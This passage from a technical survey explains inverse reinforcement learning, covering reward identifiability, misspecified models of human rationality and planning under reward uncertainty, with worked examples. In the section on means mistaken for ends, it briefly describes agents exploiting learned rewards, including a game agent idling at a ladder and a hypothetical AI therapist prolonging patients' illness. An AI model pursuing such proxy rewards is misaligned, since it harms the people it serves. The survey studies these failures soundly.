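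If the reward depends only on the state and action, redistribution has no room to operate, and entropy-regularised behaviour identifies the reward up to shaping. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described the full set of rewards that fit such a policy. In the notation of Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, they are

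R(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + f(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · f(s′)

where λ is the weight of the bonus for variety and f can be any function of the state. Whichever f the observer picks turns out to be the agent's value function under the resulting reward. There is thus one free number per state. The delivery robot has three states and two actions, so its reward function consists of six numbers. Its behaviour fixes three of them and leaves three free.

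Setting f to zero leaves R = λ · log π(a | s), which rewards the agent for doing what it usually does. This reward fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, and it is close to the trivial explanations that McGregor and colleagues found for deterministic behaviour. Still, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that this reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and discount factor stay the same.

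The ambiguity hardly matters for imitation. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, but it performs almost as well as the expert when judged by that function.

### When the environment changes

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions. Action a leads to X or Y with equal chance, and action b gives a reward of 0.5. One candidate reward function, the even reward, assigns 1 to both X and Y. Another, the lopsided reward, assigns 2 to X and 0 to Y.

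| Reward | Value of a at first | Value of a if it always leads to Y | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lopsided | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

At first, both rewards favour a equally strongly. A Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 would choose a 62% of the time under either, so watching it for longer would not show which reward it has. If the environment changes so that a always leads to Y, the even reward still favours a, but the lopsided one favours b. An observer who had settled on the wrong reward would then recommend the wrong action.

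With these two candidates, the change has to be large, because the lopsided reward favours b only once a leads to Y more than 75% of the time. Other candidates favour b after a smaller change. Suppose the reward is 27 at X and −25 at Y, which again averages 1. If the chance of reaching Y rises from 50% to 51%, the value of a falls to 0.49 × 27 − 0.51 × 25 = 0.48, and b becomes the better choice. For any change in the odds, however small, some pair of large rewards of opposite sign that used to cancel will reverse the decision.

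Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the rankings are exactly opposite. A small distance guarantees that little is lost by optimising one reward instead of the other. Their result covers any behavioural model under which redistribution leaves behaviour unchanged, including all the models in the table above. If the transition probabilities change, even in a single state, then whatever behaviour the observer saw, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

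In one example, a robot moves on a slippery grid, where trying to go right takes it straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right with equal chance. Two reward functions can both give an average reward of 1 for trying to go right. Once the floor dries and every move goes where intended, one rewards going right and the other rewards going left.

They proved the same result for a change of discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect what happens next. This time the cause is reward shaping. For example, suppose an agent can reach its destination directly or through a corridor. If we add 0.9 × 1,000 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtract 1,000 from the reward for leaving it on the next step, the two changes cancel when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.91, the route through the corridor loses 10, which could easily outweigh the agent's other rewards.

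These theorems concern the worst case. They show that a disastrous error is consistent with the behaviour, but not that it is likely. The learned reward is guaranteed to be reliable only if it would be reliable for every possible true reward, including ones that seem unlikely, such as a reward with values of 27 and −25 that happen to cancel. Skalse and Abate point out that if the true reward is probably simple or sparse (mostly zeros), and the algorithm looks for a reward of that kind, the error may be small with high probability, but they leave the details to future work.

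How much a preference for simple rewards helps depends on how simplicity is defined. A preference for sparse rewards would select the lopsided reward, which has fewer non-zero values, while a preference for rewards with few different values would select the even one. Both candidates are plausible, since many people would take an even chance of something they love over a certainty of something they like.

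### Ways to narrow the set

More evidence is the safest remedy if it comes from a different environment. If the observer of X and Y can also watch the agent when a always leads to Y, the agent will choose a with probability 62% under the even reward and 38% under the lopsided one. Cao and colleagues proved that observing behaviour under the same reward with two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, identifies the reward up to an added constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes using evidence from two experts instead of one, but this requires the experts to share the same reward function, and people often don't.

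Not every pair of environments is "sufficiently different". *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments fail if shaping with one potential in the first has the same effect on the reward as shaping with some potential in the second, because both sets of observations then fit the shaped reward too. If an observer of the delivery robot oils the dock door so that it never sticks, and watches again, this removes only one of the three free numbers. An extra reward for the delivery, followed by a small penalty for every later step in the ward, still cancels in both environments, because the door has no effect on what happens after the corridor. Watching a second robot with the same reward and a discount factor of 0.8 would tell the observer much more, leaving only the added constant undetermined.

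Another remedy is to assume something about the form of the reward. Shehab and colleagues study rewards that can change over time, which makes the ambiguity worse because each state can have a different reward at every step. They assume that changes are rare and look for the explanation with the fewest. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, extending a stretch of time for as long as one fixed reward function can explain all the behaviour in it, then starting a new stretch. They proved that this finds the fewest possible changes. They also consider rewards built from a small number of unknown features. In small grid worlds, the rewards they recovered transferred to new settings better than those from existing methods, but the grids were built to fit the assumptions.

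Economists have long used normalisation, which fixes part of the reward by convention. An observer might declare that doing nothing always pays 0, or more generally that

Σ μ(a | s) · R(s, a) = g(s)

where μ is a chosen way of averaging over actions and g is a chosen number for each state. Exactly one reward in the set meets such a condition. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* reduces finding it to two routine steps: estimate the policy from the data, then solve a linear Bellman equation. Belomestny and colleagues choose a representative by least squares instead, and state plainly that this doesn't remove the underlying ambiguity.

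A convention for fixing the reward can be wrong when the reward is used in a new setting. Suppose an observer of the delivery robot assumes that "stay" always gives a reward of 0, when staying at the dock really gives 1. The only reward function that fits both the behaviour and this convention gives −8.2 for trying the door and 5 for the delivery. This normalised reward ranks every policy correctly when γ = 0.9. When γ = 0.5, leaving the dock is slightly better than staying under the true reward (2.22 against 2), but under the normalised reward the robot should never leave. A convention based on measurement is safer. In medicine, for example, records of how patients fared under standard care could supply the values of g.

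Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how to transfer a reward between environments once a normalisation has been fixed. The obvious method, estimating the reward in the first environment and then planning with it in the second, carries errors in the estimate into the plan. Solving the equations for both environments together removes most of this effect when the errors are small, and they confirmed the advantage in a simulator of sepsis treatment. Their method makes better use of limited data, but it can't correct a mistaken normalisation, because the normalisation determines the reward that the method tries to estimate.

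### Reading off an AI agent's goal

AI agents are easier to study than people in some ways, because engineers can copy an agent, reset it and run it in thousands of environments, and they may know its discount factor. This makes the conditions of Cao and colleagues' theorem look much easier to meet. But the theorem also requires the agent to act well for its reward in each environment, so the agent has to know how each one works. An agent that keeps updating its world model could meet this requirement, but a frozen policy may not adapt, as Kenton and colleagues pointed out. Suppose a now always leads to Y, and a frozen agent still chooses a. An observer who assumes that the agent has adapted will infer the even reward, even if the agent was trained on the lopsided one.

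Some kinds of ambiguity about the reward matter more than others for determining the agent's goal. Skalse and Abate proved that, with the discount factor held fixed, two reward functions rank all lotteries over courses of events the same way exactly when they differ only by shaping and positive scaling. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, such rewards express the same goal. For example, a robot that gets 1.8 at the corridor and 3 at the ward has the same preferences as one that gets 5 at the ward. Ambiguity about shaping therefore leaves no doubt about what the agent prefers, but it becomes dangerous when an engineer copies the learned reward into another agent with a different discount factor.

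Redistribution is different, because the even and lopsided rewards are different goals. As with the coin in CoinRun, a developer who wants to know which one an agent will pursue after deployment learns much more by changing what the agent's actions lead to than by watching it longer in its training environment.

Whether looking inside the agent settles the matter depends on how its designers built it. Suppose its reward model predicts the reward from the state and action alone. After training with either the even or the lopsided reward, the model will predict 1 for a and 0.5 for b. If the two agents are also the same in every other respect, including their value functions, there is no hidden fact about which of the two rewards each agent is pursuing, so its goal is indeterminate between them rather than merely unidentified.

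## What goes wrong when the observed agent is not rational in the assumed way

Even an observer who knew exactly how the agent's choices depended on its reward found it hard to tell the even and lopsided rewards apart. Nobody knows exactly how people's choices depend on what they want. People misjudge odds, give in to temptation and forget what they were doing, and these errors are often systematic, so modelling them as random noise doesn't capture them. An observer of people therefore has to infer both what they want and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour.

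### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour alone can't reveal both. By a "planner" they mean more than the search component of a model-based agent. It is a person's whole way of turning wants into actions, biases included. Their argument has five steps:

1. A person's policy π is the result of applying a planner p to a reward function R, so that p(R) = π.
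2. For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. A planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π will do.
3. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function, however much of it the observer sees.
4. A preference for simple explanations doesn't help. Some absurd pairs of planner and reward are about as simple as any pair can be, and reversing both parts of the true pair gives another that is about as simple as the true one.
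5. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex than the absurd ones.

They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that no observation can supply.

The delivery robot's two-step task gives a small example. A nurse steers the robot out of the dock, then takes it into the ward if the door opened or charges it if the door stuck. At least five pairs produce exactly these choices:

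| Planner | Reward | What would help the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| picks the highest total reward | 5 for a delivery, 1 for charging | making deliveries |
| picks the lowest total reward | −5 for a delivery, −1 for charging | preventing deliveries |
| ignores the reward and repeats the observed choices | 0 for everything | nothing makes a difference |
| picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the nurse does, 0 otherwise | letting the nurse carry on |
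| picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the nurse does, 0 otherwise | making the nurse do anything else |

Watching the nurse in other environments would not distinguish a perfect maximiser of one reward from a perfect minimiser of its negative, because the two make the same choices everywhere. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguity between the even and lopsided rewards, which a change of environment could resolve. An assistant that knows nothing about the reward also risks a large loss. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others showing that, whatever policy such an assistant follows, its loss under some reward function is at least half the worst possible loss.

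### Why simplicity does not settle it

Simplicity, the usual ground for dismissing absurd explanations, gives little reason to reject the absurd pairs here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding one short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", to a program for a pair produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three pairs in the table can be built from the policy in a few instructions, so they are close to this minimum. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes only a short instruction. This argument assumes a programming language in which such instructions are short, since someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest program of all.

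Other measures of simplicity don't help much. If we count a program's running time as well as its length, the planner-reward pair with zero reward is still among the simplest. Requiring a simple reward favours that same pair, and requiring a simple planner favours planners that look only at immediate reward.

The fifth step is weaker, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. They point out that a realistic planner must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to give the strength of this bias for every product and person. People's judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even with the order of the questions, so a reasonable pair seems to contain information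 that the policy does not.

But a complicated pair could still be the shortest description of a complicated policy. A full record of what a person would do in every possible situation would be enormous, and a list of their wants and biases might be the most compact way to express it. The absurd pairs built from the policy would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one.

The result about reversed pairs does not depend on the conjecture, but it is less decisive than it sounds. "About as simple" allows for small differences, and a standard simplicity prior halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program. A ten-bit difference would make one pair about a thousand times more probable than the other. However, the difference need not favour the true pair. It can depend on the choice of programming language, and further observation would not correct a bias towards the wrong pair,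 because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

### What normative assumptions would add

Opposite rewards can fit the same behaviour even when the planner is sensible. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only one hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, and two rewards that are exact negatives of each other in this hand could explain her choice. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will.

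If Alice were a computer program, we could look at her code for evidence of what she wants. A program that estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half seems to want money, while one that estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half seems to want Bob. This inference works only if the variables mean what their names suggest, and Chalmers's thought loggers face the same difficulty. If Alice were human, we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. That would normally settle what she wants, but only because we already assume that people who know the cards don't play to lose what they want.

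This is a normative assumption, and people evidently have many of them. They often agree about each other's wants and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that they share assumptions beyond a preference for simplicity. Writing these assumptions down is harder. If someone watches television all evening and then says "I should have gone for a run", the remark is useful evidence only to an observer who assumes that such remarks are sincere and a better guide to what the person wants than the evening's behaviour. Ruling out specific absurd pairs isn't enough either, because one can build new ones that use one absurd pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

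Boltzmann rationality is also a normative assumption, but it is false because people's errors are not just noise. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn from data how a person plans, using weaker assumptions, such as that the person is close to noisily rational. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports that this improved very little on the Boltzmann model. Shah's team attributed the small improvement to the brittleness of the neural network that imitated the person's planning.

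### How much error the standard models tolerate

Most IRL methods choose a planner in advance and hope that it is close enough. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how close it has to be. Their observer has unlimited data and assumes a behavioural model f, while the person follows a different model g. The observer settles on a reward that would explain the behaviour if f were correct:

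f(R_learned) = g(R_true)

The question is whether the learned reward, R_learned, is always good enough, judged by two standards. The strict standard requires R_learned to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. The weaker one requires only that the two rewards have the same optimal policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the full ranking correct | Errors that leave the optimal policies correct |
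|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann-rational | a wrong β | any under which every action has some chance and the best actions are the likeliest |
| Maximum-entropy | a wrong weight on the bonus for variety | some, but with no simple description |
| Optimal | none | none |

A wrong β is harmless because, like an unknown noise level, it affects only the scale of the learned rewards. Any other error can change their ranking.

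The weaker guarantee for the Boltzmann model covers a wide class of people, including those who make occasional slips. Suppose someone orders lunch on a touchscreen and likes curry best, then soup, then salad. They choose curry 60% of the time, salad 30% and soup 10%, because the salad button is next to the curry button and they often hit it by mistake. A Boltzmann observer correctly infers that curry is the favourite but wrongly ranks salad above soup. This error matters only when curry is unavailable. The guarantee does not cover people who usually choose something other than the best option, for example because of a strong habit or temptation.

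An observer who assumes optimal behaviour can be misled by the agent's mistakes, because they will take each one as proof that the chosen action was one of the best.

None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the discount factor or about how the environment works, even by the weaker standard. Suppose a person can have a small treat now, worth 10, or a larger one at the next step, worth 15. If their discount factor is 0.5, the larger treat is worth only 7.5 to them now, so they usually take the small one. Their choices reflect this difference of 2.5, so an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and knows the value of the small treat will infer that the larger one is worth about 8.3, since 10 − 0.9 × 8.3 is about 2.5. An assistant that plans with 0.9 will then choose the small treat, although the larger one's true value at that discount factor is 13.5. Whether the assistant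 should plan with 0.9 depends on whether the person's impatience is a bias or part of what they want, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again. In any case, Skalse and Abate later proved that the guarantee fails whichever discount factor the assistant plans with, provided that actions affect what happens next.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount factor to give a nearly correct reward. Testing this required a measure of how wrong a reward is. In a 2022 analysis, Hong and colleagues had treated rewards as tables of numbers and used the ordinary distance between them. That can mislead, because a reward function with tiny values is very close to its negative, yet the two rank policies in opposite orders. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate instead compared rewards by how they rank policies.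 By this measure, very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the learned reward.

### Simulated people with known biases

Chan and colleagues measured what happens on average, rather than in the worst case that these theorems cover. They used simulated people because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the inferred one against. Each simulated person used a Bellman equation with one part altered. For example, a lower discount factor made some short-sighted, and inflating the probability of good outcomes made others optimistic. In one experiment, the simulated people acted in 20 random environments with ten states each, and an observer used exact Bayesian inference to assign probabilities to 64 candidate rewards.

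An observer that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior probabilities. In a small grid world, a short-sighted person walks to a modest reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to affect their plans. The Boltzmann observer concludes that the nearby reward is worth nearly as much as the distant one. Observers that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the Boltzmann observer. So did observers that confused a short planning horizon with a low discount factor.

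A biased person can reveal more about their reward than a rational one if the observer knows the bias. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver merging into traffic under four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the observer learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead would leave the road to overtake if the reward put enough weight on speed, and the observer gained about half the information needed to identify the right reward. In the random environments, the observer learned more from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one for all but one of the biases, provided the bias was set to a suitable strength.

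This is consistent with the worst-case theorems, because Chan's observer chose from a short list of simple candidates. In an example from Skalse and Abate, if only one kind of transition ever earns a reward, a wrong discount factor does not change which policies are optimal. The simulations are therefore good evidence that a rough model of someone's biases is useful, but each one involves a single known type of bias, and real people have many.

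### Means mistaken for ends

A sensible person can also mislead an observer. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them and eat them for their health. An assistant should cook more vegetables for someone who enjoys them but look for healthier ice cream for someone who doesn't. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a common method of reward learning fails to distinguish these two motives, which can have severe consequences.

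The method, which is also used in RLHF, asks people to compare short clips of behaviour. It assumes that they tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider where each clip leaves the agent, so that its appeal is

(sum of rewards during the clip) + V⋆(final state)

Suppose that each clip is a single transition and that people compare transitions from the same starting state. Both clips earn the same reward at the start, so people's preferences depend only on the value of the state each clip reaches. The algorithm has no term for future value, so it attributes the difference to the rewards of those states. Marklund and colleagues proved that with unlimited data, and comparisons that link all the states, the learned reward equals V⋆ plus a constant. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

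The example has three states. The waiting state has a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave it succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes the agent to a halfway state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward M and leads back to the waiting state. The agent should maximise its average reward per step.

With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, a full round takes 17 steps on average and earns a true reward of 19, or about 1.1 per step. Relative to waiting, the halfway state has a value of 16.8 and the goal has a value of 18.9. If these values become the learned reward, completing rounds earns (16.8 + 18.9) / 17 = 2.1 per step, while staying at the halfway state earns 16.8 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 at every step, the worst average possible.

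A small amount of confusion can be enough. Suppose the learned reward is

(1 − c) · r + c · V⋆

where r is the true reward and c measures how much value has leaked in. With the same numbers, the agent gets stuck once c exceeds about 13%. With M = 200 and ε = 1/150, just over 1% is enough. Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed amount of leakage, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough.

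Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. Potential shaping also uses the value of states, but it rewards only changes in value, so an agent gains nothing by staying halfway. The learned reward instead includes a state's full value at every step the agent spends there. The danger is greatest when the agent can rarely return to the states people really want but can easily remain in a state that is useful only for reaching them.

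Something similar happened in practice when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge with a learned reward. The agent climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top, because the learned reward was high for climbing the ladder, while finishing the level would have ended the game. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that teaches patients with obsessive compulsive disorder to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the therapist earned a reward for each short success, it might keep prompting short successes indefinitely, because a cured patient would stop coming. The theorems about getting stuck apply only to the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect real learned rewards to mix reward and value less neatly than their formula does.

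### When there may be no single reward to infer

All these methods assume that people have a reward function to find. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often have no common measure, so some conflicts between them have no correct resolution. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses this argument against both IRL and assistance games. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin was right, no utility function can fully represent what people value. On this view, there are no correct weights for a moderator to discover when free expression conflicts with users' safety.

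Human goals may be indeterminate as well as hard to identify, and a standard behavioural model would hide this. If a person chooses each of two careers half the time, a Boltzmann observer infers that both are equally good. A slightly higher salary in one career should then lead the person to favour it. If the careers are incomparable, it may not, because they were never exactly equal in value. The line between a preference and a bias may also be indeterminate, since people's judgements of irrationality depend on their culture and on how they are asked.

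Defenders of IRL can reply that the utility function is a working assumption and that they estimate its details from data. Spizzirri answers that this assumption is a normative commitment, and a false one if values are incommensurable. This is a good objection to treating the estimated function as a complete account of someone's values. It matters less for a delivery robot, whose reward function has to cover only a few things. Spizzirri accepts that fixed specifications are often adequate for narrow tools that people monitor.

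Another reply is to give up the complete ranking. An agent could keep several objectives separate and reject an option only if another is better on some objective and worse on none. Spizzirri objects that the agent must still choose among the remaining options by weighting the objectives, choosing arbitrarily or asking a person, and that asking about every decision is impractical. But the agent would need to ask only when the objectives conflict, and an arbitrary choice between two incomparable options need not be a mistake. The agent must, however, be able to represent incomparability, which an ordinary probability distribution over reward functions cannot do because each candidate reward function ranks every pair of outcomes, and so does their average.

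## Acting on a probability distribution over rewards

The average of several candidate reward functions is also a reward function. If an agent maximises expected reward and cannot learn more about the candidates, it behaves as if the average were its reward for certain. Uncertainty changes its behaviour only if it can learn more about the candidates or is averse to risk.

### The average-reward result

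Suppose an agent gives each candidate reward function R the probability P(R), and nothing it does or sees will change these probabilities. Under any one candidate, a policy π has an expected return E_π[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ]. Averaging over the candidates gives

Σ P(R) · E_π[ Σ γᵗ · R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_π[ Σ γᵗ · R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ], where R̄(s, a) = Σ P(R) · R(s, a)

The two sides are equal because a return is a sum, so we can add up the rewards and average over the candidates in either order. Every policy therefore gets the same score from the whole distribution as from the single function R̄, and the same policies are optimal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) points out that an agent planning in this way ignores all the uncertainty that its method obtains.

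Here is an example with two hypotheses about the correct reward, A and B, and three actions:

| Action | Reward under A (probability 0.6) | Reward under B (probability 0.4) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −10 | 2 | −10 |
| y | −10 | 10 | −2 | −10 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises expected reward picks x, accepting a 40% chance of a reward of −10. It would make the same choice if it knew for certain that the rewards for x, y and z were 2, −2 and 1. An agent that maximises worst-case reward picks z.

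### What information is worth

Now suppose the agent can ask which hypothesis is correct, but asking reduces its reward by 2. After a truthful answer, it can pick x or y to get 10 under either hypothesis, so asking first yields 8. Without asking, it can expect only 2. The value of information is the difference between 10 and 2, so the agent should be willing to give up as much as 8 in reward for the answer.

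The forum post *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* argues that people who expect an uncertain agent to be careful are really thinking of expected information gain, which is how far the agent expects its beliefs to move. The post is right that uncertainty alone does nothing, but beliefs can also move without changing any decision. Suppose the answer is correct only 55% of the time. If the agent hears "B", its probability for A falls from 0.6 to 0.55, and x still has an expected reward of 1.02, slightly more than z. The agent therefore picks x whatever it hears, and the answer adds nothing to its expected reward. If the answer is correct 80% of the time, it raises the expected reward from 2 to 6, so asking is again worthwhile even after subtracting 2 for the question.

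An agent can plan for such opportunities by treating the correct reward function as a hidden part of the state, as in the POMDP of the delivery robot. According to the course page *Value Uncertainty*, an optimal planner of this kind will in principle avoid anything catastrophic under any plausible reward function while it efficiently learns more. This claim needs a condition on how much reward the agent gives up to get information. If asking reduced the reward by 9, the optimal planner would choose x without asking and accept the risk. The page itself lists two other obstacles: misspecification, and guarantees that may not hold under approximate inference.

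### One objective over histories

An agent that asks and then does x or y may seem to adopt a different goal depending on the answer. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, show that one fixed objective describes it just as well. Let h be a complete history, R(h) its total reward under candidate R, and P(R | h) the probability that the agent's update rule gives to R after that history. Define

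R*(h) = Σ P(R | h) · R(h)

Maximising expected reward under the agent's final beliefs is the same as maximising the expected value of R*. In the example, R* gives 8 to the history "ask, hear A, do x", −12 to "ask, hear A, do y" and 2 to "do x without asking". These values are all fixed before the agent starts. The agent can use the answer to choose the action that scores better, but the answer doesn't change any history's score.

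An agent can therefore be uncertain about its reward and still have a determinate goal. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, an agent with a definite prior and update rule has a determinate goal even if it gives A and B equal probability. Its goal would be indeterminate if, for example, the agent were a trained network and nothing about the network determined which prior it had.

The single objective predicts what the agent will do but doesn't show how much reward it loses by not knowing the correct hypothesis. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* makes a related point about Bayesian regret, which is how much less reward an agent earns than one that knew the true environment from the start. An agent that can't ask earns 2 on average by choosing x, while one that knew the correct hypothesis would earn 10, so the regret is 8. If we replace the hidden rewards with their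 averages, x becomes the best possible action and the regret is 0.

The worst-case agent has a definite rule for choosing but no single objective of this kind. It is indifferent between x and y, since either could give a reward of −10, but it prefers to toss a fair coin between them, because the toss has an expected reward of 0 under both hypotheses. This violates the independence axiom, so no utility function represents its preferences over lotteries.

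### Putting the candidates on a common scale

Suppose we double every reward under B. An agent certain of B would rank the three actions as before. But the averages are now −2 for x, 2 for y and 1.4 for z, so the maximiser switches from x to y. Its choice depends on how large the differences in reward are under B compared with A, which cannot be determined from the ranking of actions under each hypothesis.

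Behaviour may not show how the scales of A and B compare either, because IRL can recover a reward's scale only if the observer knows how noisy the person's choices are. Even then, the comparison assumes that people are equally careful whether their reward is A or B.

One way to impose a common scale is to rescale each candidate so that its best available option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. The averages are then 0.6 for x, 0.4 for y and 0.55 for z, whether or not the rewards under B are doubled. However, the result depends on which options are available. Suppose there is also an action w, with a reward of −1,000 under A and 0 under B. The agent has no reason to choose w, but w is so bad under A that x, y and z now all score close to 1 there. The average for y rises to 0.99 while x stays at 0.6, so adding w makes the agent switch from x to y. Dividing each candidate by its standard deviation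 across the options, another common normalisation, has the same problem here.

Both methods also erase real differences in importance. If A concerns someone's lunch and B concerns their medication, the agent should not treat the two as equally important. A designer could instead pick something that matters equally under every candidate and use it as the unit. Charging served as the unit for the delivery robot, which earned 1 for a step of charging under both of its candidates. The choice of unit is another normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

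A worst-case agent needs the reward functions to share a zero as well as a unit. Adding 100 to every reward under B in the original table raises all three averages by 40, so the maximiser's choice doesn't change. But every action now gets its lowest reward under A, so the worst-case agent switches from z to x.

### Inverse reward design

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir derive a distribution over rewards from an expert's actions. In inverse reward design, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive one from a reward function written by a designer. They treat this function, which they call the proxy, as evidence of what the designer wants in the environment the designer had in mind.

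In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never considers lava, so her proxy says nothing sensible about it. The robot reasons as follows:

1. It works out how a robot following the proxy would behave in Alice's training environment.
2. For each candidate true reward, it calculates how good that behaviour would be.
3. It compares this with what other proxies would have achieved, and gives more probability to candidates for which Alice's proxy was a good choice.

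The second and third steps rest on a behavioural model of the designer:

P(proxy | R) ∝ exp( β · expected return, under R, of the behaviour the proxy produces in training )

where β measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The training environment contains no lava, so the proxy is equally likely whatever Alice thinks of lava. The robot's beliefs about lava therefore stay as they were in its prior.

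This inference would not keep a robot that maximised expected reward away from lava. If its prior treats a bonus for lava and an equal penalty as equally likely, the expected reward for lava is zero and the robot has no reason to go round it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore add risk aversion. The robot samples reward functions from its posterior and chooses the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample.

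They tested this on small grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. When the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, it crossed lava in a much smaller share of runs with inverse reward design than when it treated the proxy as the true reward. In a harder version, the robot saw each square as 50 noisy numbers, and nobody had defined a category for lava. The method still worked well when Alice's proxy was fitted directly to those numbers, but less well when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

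The results depended on whether the robot took the worst case over the whole route or separately at each step. Suppose a route crosses one square of lava and one of mud. One candidate reward function gives lava −10 and mud 10, and another gives the reverse. Either candidate gives the whole route 0, but a robot that takes the worst case at each step scores it −20. The stepwise version is more cautious, and it was more reliable in the experiments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that this is because the sample then needs at least one function that penalises each bad terrain, but no single function has to penalise them all.

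They also had to choose a common zero for the candidate rewards, and they tried three options. The first gives the starting state the same value under every candidate, so a very unsure robot tends to stay where it is. The second uses the average features of the behaviour the proxy produced in training, so an unsure robot tries to repeat that behaviour. The third subtracts a measure of how much reward each candidate makes available overall. The second option worked best, probably because the test maps closely resembled the training maps.

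This caution makes the robot avoid everything unfamiliar, even a giant pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem for each proxy it considers, and it can fail if no candidate comes close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the key to using the posterior well will be asking the designer follow-up questions. In the earlier example, such a question is worth 8, while caution alone earns 1.

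### Degrees of caution

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) says a risk-averse policy aims to choose actions whose rewards vary little across the sampled reward functions, and describes worst-case planning as one way to do this. But worst-case planning and penalising variance can lead to different choices. An action that gives a reward of 1 under A and 101 under B is never worse than z, but an agent that penalises variance heavily enough would still choose z.

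The k-of-N criterion allows degrees of caution between the average and the worst case. The agent draws N reward functions from its distribution, keeps the k under which its policy does worst, and averages over those. With k = N this is the ordinary average. With k = 1 and N = 2, both draws are A with probability 0.36, so x scores 0.36 × 10 − 0.64 × 10 = −2.8 and the agent prefers z.

*Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) combines this criterion with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained on the same data to predict rewards, each from a different random starting point. The networks' predictions tend to be similar on familiar inputs and differ on new ones, so they can stand in for a posterior distribution.

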